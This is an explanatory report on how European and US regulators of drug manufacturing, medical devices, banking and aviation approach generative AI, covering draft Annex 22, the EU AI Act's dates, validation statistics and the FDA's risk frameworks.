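# How Drug, Medical Device, Banking and Aviation Regulators Limit Generative AI

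## How regulated industries approve software, and why generative AI is hard to approve

Companies that make medicines, build medical devices, lend money or fly aircraft answer to regulators for the software they use, because a software error can injure a patient, spoil a batch of tablets, hide a bank's losses or endanger a flight. Many of these companies now want to use generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content. The best-known kind is the large language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. Regulators in all four industries are deciding which tasks generative AI may do and which must stay with people or with fixed, tested software. They have not settled on one rule. European drug regulators have drafted an exclusion, device regulators are discussing a risk grid, US bank supervisors have left a gap in their guidance, and European aviation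 officials have drawn up levels of authority that a machine may have.

### The older bargain

The software rules in these industries differ in wording but work in much the same way. A company may rely on a program if it can show beforehand, in writing, what the program does.

A drug manufacturer might use a machine at the end of a production line to weigh each tablet and reject any lighter than 495 milligrams or heavier than 505. The manufacturer first writes down the machine's intended use, which is to reject tablets outside those limits, for this product, on this line. It also decides before testing what will count as a pass, so that it can't choose a pass mark to fit the results. For example, the machine might have to reject every one of 200 tablets known to be out of range. The manufacturer then runs the test and keeps the results. Regulators call this validation, meaning documented evidence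 that a system does what it should under defined conditions. After the test, the manufacturer freezes the program at the version that passed. If the vendor later offers an update, the manufacturer must record and assess the change and retest the machine where needed, a duty called change control. A named person signs for all of this, so an inspector who finds underweight tablets knows whom to ask.

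Approval systems are built on the assumption that a product will not change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at a point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. A manufacturer that wants to change the device generally has to make a new submission. In European drug factories, the main text on computerised systems is still Annex 11 of the EU's manufacturing guide, which was last substantively updated in 2011 and, according to European Pharmaceutical Review, was not written with machine learning in mind.

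Aviation engineers break down what an aircraft must do into requirements for each system, then for each piece of software, and test every piece against its own requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) explained in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that this method is difficult to apply to systems that learn from data. The performance of such a system depends heavily on the data, and engineers may be unable to describe its behaviour fully by breaking down requirements.

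### Three properties that strain it

The tablet weigher is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, so one test with a 490-milligram tablet shows what the machine will do with the next one. A language model's output is usually probabilistic. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text and draws one at random according to those probabilities. A quality manager who asks a model three times to summarise a complaint about cracked tablets might get the batch number in the first two summaries but not the third. One run therefore proves little, and the manager has to run the request many times to estimate a failure rate. A model that fails once in 100 runs will still produce 300 clean runs in a row about one time in twenty (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05). So at the usual 95 percent confidence, even 300 clean runs cannot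 rule out a failure rate just under 1 percent, and they cover only that one complaint. Engineers can reduce the variation by making the model always pick the likeliest next piece, but it may then repeat the same mistake.

Models that learn during use cause a different problem. A static model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, stay as its makers set them before use. An adaptive (some regulators say "dynamic") model keeps learning from new data while in use. Imagine a camera that inspects glass vials for scratches and learns from its operators' corrections. In January it passes validation by catching 99 of 100 test scratches. Over the spring, tired night-shift operators accept vials with faint scratches, the camera learns to do the same, and by June it catches only 90. Nobody has opened a change-control record because nobody has released a new version, yet the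 January results no longer describe the camera's performance.

A product can also change suddenly even if it does not learn during use. Many AI products are built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that an outside vendor often runs. Replacing that model with a newer one is an ordinary change that change control is meant to handle, but the company can assess the change only if it knows the vendor has made it.

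Generative AI is also hard to approve because its inputs and outputs are open-ended. The weigher takes in one number and gives one of two answers, while a chatbot takes in anything a person can type and can return any text. A hospital might install a chatbot to explain exercises after knee surgery, and a patient might ask it whether she can double her painkillers. The chatbot answers, although the hospital never intended that use and no tester thought of the question. No answer sheet could list every acceptable reply. The Congressional Research Service points to related problems with generative devices, including false content, opaque training data and performance that varies between settings. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices and, as far as the Service could tell, none was generative.

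A system can have any of these properties without the others.

| System | Learns during use? | Same input, same output? | Inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet weigher | No | Yes | One number in; accept or reject out |
| Frozen language model | No | Usually not | Open-ended |
| Vial camera that learns from corrections | Yes | Yes, between updates | Images in; accept or reject out |
| Bank risk simulation with random draws | No | Not unless staff fix the random numbers | Set figures in; set figures out |

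A frozen language model is static, so a rule against only adaptive models would allow it, even though its output is usually probabilistic and always open-ended. The 2025 draft of Annex 22, a proposed European rule for drug factories, kept both adaptive and probabilistic models out of critical uses, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

### The criticality-based allow-list

A common way to allow some AI while keeping the older approach to software approval is a criticality-based allow-list. It sorts tasks by how much harm an error could do, sorts models by their properties, and specifies which kinds of model may be used for which tasks. For any other task, a person must stand between the model and the task.

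Sorting the tasks means deciding which uses are critical. A use is critical if an error can directly harm safety, product quality or the reliability of required records, or cause equivalent harm in another sector, such as misstating a bank's losses. Releasing a batch of medicine for sale is plainly critical, and drafting slides for a training day mostly is not. Tasks between these are harder to classify. Summarising complaints resembles clerical work, for example, but a summary could omit the only report of a contaminated vial. Regulators have long sorted products by risk in a similar way. The FDA puts devices into Class I, II or III for low, moderate and high risk, and the class largely determines what the manufacturer must show before sale.

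Sorting models by their properties is a newer practice. The European Union has begun to do this for a narrow purpose in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends its general law on artificial intelligence. A new annex gives separate codes to systems that learn from their environment, to generative AI, and to emerging technologies, including AI agents (AI systems that plan several steps and use tools to carry them out). The codes show which technologies an assessment body is competent to judge, but they don't limit what a model may do. An allow-list goes further by tying permission to the type of model. In a drug factory, it might let a static model with deterministic output inspect vials after validation, let a language model draft the training slides, and forbid the language model to release a batch.

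For the complaint summaries, the only case left, the scheme relies on a person to decide. The model has an advisory role, providing only information or recommendations. When a person must check or approve an output before it takes effect, this is called a human in the loop.

Under EASA's position on AI tools in approved aviation organisations, a tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for the job, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. The check therefore replaces evidence about the model, which is justified only if the reviewer catches the errors. But people are prone to automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it, and EASA warns that merely placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

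### The regulators and the force of their documents

The European Commission publishes the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for making medicines of consistent quality. RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI* reports that a working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency wrote the current proposals with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, an international network of inspectorates. In the United States, the FDA oversees drug manufacturing and regulates medical devices. In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies assess most devices above the lowest risk class. US banks answer mainly to the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The main aviation authorities are EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration.

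The documents these bodies publish vary greatly in legal force. Binding law comes from a legislature or an agency authorized by one, and a company that breaks it risks penalties or the loss of its licence. In guidance, a regulator explains how it interprets the law and what it hopes to see, but a company may take a different approach if it can justify it. A draft is a text that a regulator proposes to adopt but may still rewrite or drop. A discussion paper comes earlier, when the regulator raises an idea and invites comment.

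A regulator's idea can start in a discussion paper and later become law. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes in advance how it will modify a device and assess the modifications. Congress wrote such plans into statute in 2022, and in August 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on what a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain. A manufacturer therefore has a legal right to submit a plan, but the guidance on how to write it is not binding.

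Much of what regulators have written about generative AI ranks low on this scale. Annex 22 began as a draft. EASA's detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, and the June 2026 issue of its concept paper on AI are both proposals. Guidance can matter more than the word suggests, though, because inspectors judge European drug factories against the GMP guide.

### The EU AI Act and its dates

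The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is a binding law that spans the four sectors. Apart from outright bans, its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, arrange for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure.

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as deciding who gets credit. The second is when the system is a product covered by one of the existing product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The 2026 amendments narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

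Annex I has two sections. Companies with products in Section A must meet both the Act's requirements and the product law. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the high-risk requirements apply only if the sector's own rules include them.

Medical devices are in Section A. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI devices need a notified body's assessment, which automatically makes them high-risk. Only a narrow group that manufacturers may certify themselves can avoid that classification. For aviation, the Act instead requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules, and EASA's November 2025 proposal is a step towards such rules. Annex III covers banks' use of AI to assess people's creditworthiness, though financial supervisors keep their primary role, according to the law firm Cooley. Neither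 annex lists the law on medicines, so an AI model that helps run a drug factory is not high-risk on that ground alone.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the European Union postponed both dates in amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Sector | How the Act's high-risk requirements reach it | Start date |
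|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Directly, alongside device law (Annex I, Section A) | 2 August 2028 |
| Aviation | Through future aviation rules | Depends on those rules |
| Banks | Directly, for credit assessment of individuals (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Drug manufacturing | No route specific to the sector | None |

Since 27 July 2026, the Commission has had a duty to consider the AI Act's requirements in aviation rules, but those rules have no fixed date. Some summaries obscure this. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, for instance, gives aviation equipment as an example of the August 2028 group.

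If a system's type and model reached the market before the high-risk duties start to apply to such systems, it is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. This again favours products whose design stays fixed. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also adopt secondary legislation that reduces the Act's duties wherever a Section A law already gives equal protection.

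Medical devices may be exempted from most of the requirements due to apply to them in August 2028. In the 2026 amendments, legislators moved machinery from Section A to Section B but left devices in Section A, despite lobbying from manufacturers. A separate Commission proposal of December 2025, still before the legislators, would move devices too. AI devices would then remain within the Act's scope but be exempt from its high-risk requirements, though the Commission could set specific requirements later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026). Several member states supported the proposal in June, and some wanted fuller powers to write AI requirements into device law, according to a progress report, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). The European Parliament was then aiming to vote early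 in 2027, but by 25 November it had brought the vote forward to December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Until Parliament and Council agree on a text, device makers have to prepare for August 2028.

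## Pharmaceutical manufacturing: the draft European rule against generative AI in critical uses

The EU AI Act does not specifically cover drug manufacturing, so European rules on AI there will come mainly from the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on a draft Annex 22 to that guide, "Artificial Intelligence", which would bar generative AI from all critical uses. The annex was still a draft in early November 2026, and its drafters were reconsidering the ban.

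In 2025, a working group of national inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) was revising Annex 11, the guide's text on computerised systems. During that revision the group decided to give AI its own annex, Annex 22, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). It wrote the annex with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S). PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025) also lists the annex as an addition to the scheme's own guide, so a final version could apply to factories far outside the EU. Manufacturers who export to the EU have to meet its standards wherever they operate, as Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*.

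### Which models the draft admits

The annex would apply in addition to Annex 11. It covers models used in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. To determine whether it may use a model in such an application, a manufacturer works through four conditions, in the order they appear in the draft that PIC/S published.

The manufacturer first determines whether programmers wrote out every rule the model follows, as they did for the tablet weigher, or the model learned from data. Annex 11 applies in both cases, and Annex 22 also applies if the model learned from data.

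The draft also requires a model that learned from data to be static, meaning that it does not keep learning during use. A vial inspection camera that keeps learning from its operators' corrections would fail this requirement, because such models "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

The model must also have deterministic output, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The draft calls models without this property "probabilistic", but a deterministic model can still report probabilities. For example, a vision model that reports a 93 percent chance that a vial is cracked is deterministic if the same image always yields 93 percent, rather than 93 percent on one run and 71 percent on the next.

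Finally, the draft excludes generative AI and large language models by name from critical uses, even if a person checks their output. A manufacturer may use a language model only in non-critical work, with qualified staff responsible for making sure that the output suits its purpose. For models that meet all four conditions, however, clauses 3.3 and 10.5 let a manufacturer do less testing if a trained and monitored operator makes the decision. The draft does not mention AI agents, so manufacturers would have to classify them by the same properties.

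### What an admitted model has to show

A company that makes an injectable medicine might want to replace the people who inspect its filled vials with a camera and a vision model. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper from IFPMA, the international association of research-based drug companies, lists this among the practical uses of AI. Some jurisdictions require inspection of every filled vial, but human inspection is slow and older image-processing software rejects many good vials.

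The company first has to describe the intended use. An expert in the process describes the images the model will receive, including rare variations, and identifies the model's limitations. Where it matters, the expert divides the inputs into subgroups, for instance by factory site, equipment or type of defect.

Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes an AI tool that misrated deviations at one of a European company's sites. Deviations are departures from procedure that a factory must record and investigate. The tool rated every deviation at the site low or medium, though some deserved a high rating. It had learned from a factory that made sterile products, and it looked for words such as "sterile", but this site did packaging. Nobody noticed the problem until the company compared several months of ratings by site.

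The company sets the pass mark before testing. Under clause 4.3, the company can't set the mark below what its current process achieves, so it needs to know how many defects its human inspectors catch. According to Drapeau, most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human work they want to automate.

The test images must be new to the model. Staff who develop the model must not have access to them, and the company must log every access. The final test should not include vials that the company used in training. If a firm is too small to keep its staff apart, someone who has seen the test data may work on the model only alongside a colleague who has not. The draft also discourages using generative AI to produce test data. Labels need checking too, perhaps by several experts, because if someone labels a cracked vial as sound, a model that correctly rejects it will be marked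 wrong.

During the test, the system records which features of each image led to the decision. Techniques such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each part of the input contributed, and a heat map can display the result. From the map, a reviewer might discover that the model recognises cracked vials by the grey tray they were all photographed on, in which case it would score perfectly in the test but fail on the production line. The system also logs the model's confidence in each answer, and the company should consider having the model return "undecided" when confidence is very low.

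Once the model is in use, change control covers the model, its system and the whole process around it. Switching to a new glass supplier would count as a change, because the clause covers physical objects the model uses as input. The company also has to monitor the model's performance and watch for drift, which occurs when the inputs gradually become less like those in the test.

### How many defective vials the test needs

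The draft requires a test set large enough for "adequate statistical confidence" but gives no number. Suppose the human inspectors catch 95 percent of defective vials, and the company wants to show with 95 percent confidence that the model does at least as well.

A model that catches exactly 95 percent of defective vials will catch *n* in a row with probability 0.95^*n*. The company needs to choose *n* so that a model no better than the inspectors would have less than a 5 percent chance of catching them all. That chance is 0.051 with 58 vials and 0.048 with 59, so 59 defective vials with no misses are enough. To show a detection rate of at least 99 percent in the same way, the company needs 299 vials, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05.

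The 59-vial test is small but strict. A model that catches 99 percent of defects, far more than the inspectors do, would still miss at least one of the 59 vials about 45 percent of the time. A larger test can allow some misses and still support the same claim.

| Defective vials in the test | Misses allowed | Chance that a model catching 99% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
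| 300 | 8 | More than 99% |

The company must decide in advance how large the test will be and how many misses it will allow. It can't rerun a failed test until the model passes by chance, because the draft requires it to investigate any failure and record how many times it has used the test data.

Each subgroup also needs enough test data, so a company that wants to make the 95 percent claim for each of five defect types needs at least 295 defective vials. If one vial in 1,000 is defective, the company would have to inspect about 59,000 to find even 59 defective ones. It could damage vials on purpose, but it would then have to show that they represent real defects. It also needs sound vials, because a model that rejected every vial would catch every defect.

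The inspectors' 95 percent detection rate is an estimate. If they caught 190 of 200 defective vials in a trial, their true rate could plausibly be from 91 to 97 percent. A cautious company might therefore aim to show 97 percent, which requires catching all 99 defective vials in a test of 99.

### Where a vendor-hosted language model falls short

Even if the draft dropped the sentence that excludes language models, its other controls would still keep most of them out. For example, a company might want a commercial model, running on the vendor's servers, to read deviation reports and rate each one minor, major or critical. Drapeau, who has long experience running sterile-process tests, identifies four of the draft's controls that such a model can hardly satisfy, though some are more serious obstacles than others.

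Change control is the most serious problem. The vendor can change the model's parameters, the standing instructions it adds to every request, or the filters around the model, and the company may never learn of it. A contract could help if the vendor agreed to keep one version of the model running and announce any change to the rest of the service.

The company would also have to review the documentation of the model's training and testing, because clause 2.2 also covers models from outside suppliers, but vendors may refuse to provide it. *Innovation and Regulation* (McGhee, 2026), an unofficial summary of a talk by the Danish medicines inspector Ib Alstrup, describes an inspection of clinical trial practice at a large drug company. Inspectors found that the company had relied on a vendor's assurances and had never validated a critical cloud system. The vendor then refused to deal with the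 auditors, and a product's approval was delayed by four months. The system was not an AI model, but a company that relied on a vendor's model in this way would be in the same position.

Getting independent test data is a smaller obstacle than Drapeau suggests. He argues that no company can prove that its test cases, or documents much like them, were absent from a training set it cannot inspect. That is true of old or published material, but clause 6.1 allows a company to collect test data after training has finished. If the vendor states when training ended and then freezes the model, deviation reports written later cannot have been in the training data. They may closely resemble reports that were, so the test could still overstate how well the model handles unusual cases.

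Feature attribution works less well for a large language model than for a small classifier. The company can ask the model why it rated a deviation minor, but the answer is also generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the rating. A convincing but inaccurate explanation could mislead an inspector more than no explanation would.

Confidence scores have a similar weakness. A language model's probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is, and a false sentence can be highly likely. The problem is milder in the rating task because the model only chooses among three labels, and the company can check how often labels assigned a 90 percent probability are right. The company has no such simple check for a model that writes the whole investigation report.

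Some of these difficulties arise because the vendor controls the model, and others come from the technology itself. The company could tell which are which by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download, on its own servers.

| Requirement | Vision model trained in-house | Language model on a vendor's servers | Open-weight language model on the company's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
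| No unapproved changes | Yes | Only if the vendor guarantees it | Yes |
| Documentation of training | Yes | Only what the vendor discloses | Only what the developer has published |
| Test data new to the model | Yes | With reports written after training | With reports written after training |
| Features behind each decision | Yes | Very limited | Limited |
| Useful confidence score | Yes, after checking | For simple labels, if the vendor supplies it | For simple labels |

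### A language model that always gives the same answer

The draft's third condition, deterministic output, is partly an engineering problem, and engineers have made progress on it. An operator can stop a language model from choosing words at random, which in theory makes it deterministic, but in practice the same question can still produce different answers.

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Servers process users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers round. For example, a machine that keeps three digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101. These differences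 are tiny in a real model, but they can tip a close choice between two words and make the rest of the text diverge, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

The team sent a large open-weight model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the key operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate trial with a smaller model, the change increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

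A frozen language model with this modification would meet the draft's first three conditions, because it learned from data, does not change during use, and gives identical outputs for identical inputs. It would still fail the fourth, which excludes language models by name. The draft introduces that exclusion with the words "Following the above", as if it followed from the earlier conditions. It does not follow for a reproducible model, so the exclusion would need a different justification.

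Reproducibility reduces the testing needed, since one run per question is enough, and it lets an investigator recreate an output months later. It does not improve accuracy, since the model can repeat the same mistake every time. The model may also answer correctly when an operator writes "cracked stopper" and wrongly when the operator writes "stopper has a crack", so a company would still have to test many wordings of each question. The case against language models in critical uses therefore rests on false and unpredictable content, which a deterministic model can also produce.

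### The consultation and the case for a risk-based rule

The consultation closed on 7 October 2025. EMA (2026) put the number of comments on Annex 22 at about 1,300 in its notes of a February meeting with industry. McGhee's summary of Alstrup's talk gives 5,600. The larger figure may include comments on the other two texts in the consultation, Annex 11 and Chapter 4 (on documentation). Annex 11 alone drew around 2,900 comments, according to *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026), a report from an industry conference in Copenhagen.

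Many respondents told the regulators not to ban particular technologies, and to base permission instead on a model's purpose, the harm it could do and the controls around it. At the February meeting, industry associations asked the regulators to allow generative AI even in critical uses, provided there was a robust framework for managing the risk. The regulators replied that they had no position yet.

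IFPMA makes the fullest version of this argument. In its paper, it calls the draft very prescriptive and restrictive, and warns that the draft could spread through PIC/S before regulators have agreed on a common approach. It proposes to build on ICH Q9, the international guideline on quality risk management that drug factories already use, and to add rules only for hazards that existing texts don't cover. IFPMA also argues that regulators may expect more of software than of people, and that a fair comparison would start by measuring how well people do the job. For models that learn during use, it suggests that a company could agree in advance with regulators on the performance that every updated version must reach.

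The request for a human baseline is reasonable, and clause 4.3 of the draft already depends on one. But IFPMA's examples of generative AI are modest. Drafting reports and summaries, analysing trends and searching a company's knowledge would all support trained staff, and the draft would permit much of this as non-critical work. The exclusion would matter more for text that enters required records, such as a summary in an application to a regulator, where a false statement could harm data integrity. The paper gives no data on how often language models make such errors in factory documents.

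Drapeau argues instead that drug factories already depend on staff, whose work varies widely, and manage that variation through training, procedures and named responsibility. He proposes that a company qualify a specific person to use a specific version of a system for a specific task, and repeat the qualification when any of these changes. The analogy is useful but incomplete, as he partly concedes. Operators can watch the process they perform, but a reviewer of AI output sees only the finished text, which is equally fluent whether it is right or wrong.

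Inspectors worry about that fluency. In McGhee's account, Alstrup said that language models present false information confidently and that their training makes them more likely to answer when they should indicate uncertainty. He set out three options for critical uses. Regulators could keep the exclusion and accept that it would hold back innovation. They could allow language models with human review, although people grow less vigilant when a system is usually right, and there may be too much text to check properly. Or they could rely on technical guardrails, which are controls around the model that block or flag bad outputs.

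The drafters also had trouble with the word "critical", which some reviewers took in the broader sense it has elsewhere in GMP. Alstrup's group was considering wording aimed at uses where an error would do great harm and be hard to detect. That would be a sensible change. A model that drops a single contaminated vial from a summary may do great harm because nobody downstream will know to look for it, whereas one that proposes a mixing temperature far outside the machine's range can do little damage because the machine will reject it.

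### The expert workshop and the wait for a final text

In a May 2026 interview, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), the chair of the inspectors' working group, Brendan Cuddy, said the drafters had to decide whether the text could shift its focus from the type of model, deterministic or probabilistic, to the model's effect on patients and products and how a company can reduce the risk.

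EMA held a workshop on that question on 30 June and 1 July. Experts presented evidence in public on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists six topics, three led by speakers from the European drug industry's federation and three by speakers from two professional societies for drug manufacturing. EMA also invited academics and other regulators, but people close to the industry gave the opening statements on every topic.

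EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page announcing the workshop, asks how far guardrails can reliably prevent invented data, what evidence would prove it, and how guardrails can stay effective when the underlying model changes. It also asks whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough, and whether the effort could become so great that a company should not use generative AI for the task.

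Drapeau reasons that regulators would not spend two days on guardrails for a technology they had no intention of reconsidering. The questions support him, but they are consistent with either a narrower exclusion or no exclusion. EMA expected a report from the workshop, but it had not appeared when Drapeau wrote in August.

EMA's documents give different dates for the final Annex 22. In February the agency expected publication by the end of 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the European Commission. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of its data steering group, put publication in early 2027. The last two dates are compatible if the inspectors finish in December and the Commission publishes a few weeks later. The inspectors plan to update Annex 11 and Chapter 4 in parallel,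 so a delay to either could hold up Annex 22.

Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft on 4 November, and the inspectors' last scheduled meeting of the year was on 25 and 26 November. The exclusion has no force until a final text takes effect. A factory that uses a language model today must comply with the 2011 version of Annex 11 and the rest of the guide, including the general duty to validate computerised systems.

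### The FDA's draft on credibility

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI for drugs does not set limits by type of model. It covers AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, including in manufacturing. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, and even final FDA guidance does not bind companies.

The FDA's central idea is credibility, meaning justified trust in a model for one defined use. A company follows seven steps. It states the question the model will help answer, defines the model's role, and assesses the risk. It then plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that role. If it is not, the company can gather more evidence, add other controls, or give the model a smaller role.

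Risk in this scheme depends on model influence, which is the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is the harm a wrong decision could do. One of the FDA's examples is an AI system that checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to a wrong dose, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before release, which reduces the model's influence and therefore the overall risk.

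The FDA's scheme could allow a language model that rates deviations, whereas the European draft would exclude it if the rating were a critical use. The company would still need evidence that the ratings are accurate, and would have to keep that evidence up to date when the vendor changed the model. The FDA leaves more to judgement, so two companies with the same model might prepare quite different evidence and find out whether it is enough only from the agency's response.

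The FDA's draft covers evidence behind regulatory decisions, while Annex 22 would govern daily factory operations. In the United States, the FDA regulates those operations under its existing manufacturing rules, which it applied to AI-generated documents in an April 2026 warning letter to the manufacturer Purolea.

European and US regulators have tried to keep their approaches aligned. EMA and the FDA jointly published principles for good AI practice in drug development in January 2026, though IFPMA notes that these do not specifically address manufacturing. An early EMA paper on models of manufacturing processes referred to the engineering standard that the FDA uses to judge computer models, but according to IFPMA, EMA has since dropped the standard's terminology.

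## Medical devices: grading generative AI by what it does and the harm of an error

The FDA's device centre is considering a scheme that resembles the agency's draft for drugs. The centre would judge a generative AI product by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, and would not exclude any type of model. The scheme appears in an August 2026 discussion paper, which is neither guidance nor policy. It covers only software that counts as a medical device under US law, and much health software falls outside that definition.

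### When software is a device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, AI is a device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The FDA typically does not regulate AI for administrative work such as scheduling or billing. The same language model could therefore be part of both a regulated diagnostic tool and an unregulated billing tool. According to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), foundation models are generally not devices themselves, because their developers do not usually intend them for a medical purpose. The company that builds a medical product on the model needs the authorisation.

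Intended use is harder to define for a product like the knee-surgery chatbot, which can answer almost any question. The FDA warned in 2024 that without a well-defined intended use, it may struggle to classify a device and therefore to determine which requirements apply.

Congress has exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions, known as clinical decision support. To qualify, the software has to meet four conditions:

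- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or published guidelines.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software.

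For example, a program might read a patient's record and suggest that the doctor prescribe a lower dose of an antibiotic because the patient's kidneys are weak. The program may be exempt if it also displays the kidney test result and the relevant dosing guideline, so that the doctor can check the suggestion against both. It is not exempt if it sends the suggestion straight to the patient.

The FDA updated its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces or directs it, and whether the professional can review the basis of the recommendation. A doctor can use a reason generated by a language model for this review only if they can compare it with something outside the model,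 such as the clinical guideline itself.

### From two advisory meetings to a discussion paper

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside advisers, first met on 20 and 21 November 2024 to discuss generative AI devices. An FDA summary of the first day describes three ways to evaluate them, each with a drawback. Standard test sets allow large-scale comparison, but developers may fit their models too closely to the tests. Expert reviewers can adapt to the clinical setting but are expensive and subjective. Automated evaluation by another model needs careful oversight. On the second day, the committee discussed monitoring the devices after sale.

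The meeting did not produce agreement. The device industry group AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its approval pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The committee met again on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. By then the FDA had authorised at least 1,200 AI devices, but none for a mental health condition, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations*.

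On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. Many companies had expected draft guidance next. According to the FDA's web page for the paper, it is not draft or final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and does not communicate what evidence the agency expects in future applications. The FDA also left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

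The FDA has given several generative AI tools breakthrough designation, which gives a company closer contact with reviewers and faster review, but not permission to sell the product. MedTech Dive lists tools from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, and the Congressional Research Service also lists a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. By September the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, but the health department still counted no generative ones among them. That count evidently leaves out UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 and which combines a language-model conversation with a fixed protocol.

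### The two axes

In the paper, a function's risk rises along two axes. The first is activity. The least active functions provide non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack. Next are functions that direct a person to act, followed by those that act under a clinician's supervision and those that act fully autonomously. The second axis is the consequence of relying on an incorrect output, from limited to severe.

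Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reproduces several of the FDA's examples. It is a detailed guide from a consultancy that helps companies get such devices authorised.

| Activity | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Directs a person to act | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain; how to adjust basal insulin |
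| Acts autonomously | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep | Starting a set of orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

A patient with chest pain who wrongly stays at home may die of a heart attack, even if the software only displays advice on a screen. Too much basal insulin, the long-acting insulin that controls blood sugar between meals, can cause dangerously low blood sugar. The antibiotic system acts without a person, but fewer things can go wrong because a test has already confirmed the infection. Clot-dissolving drugs help if a clot caused the stroke but can kill if bleeding caused it.

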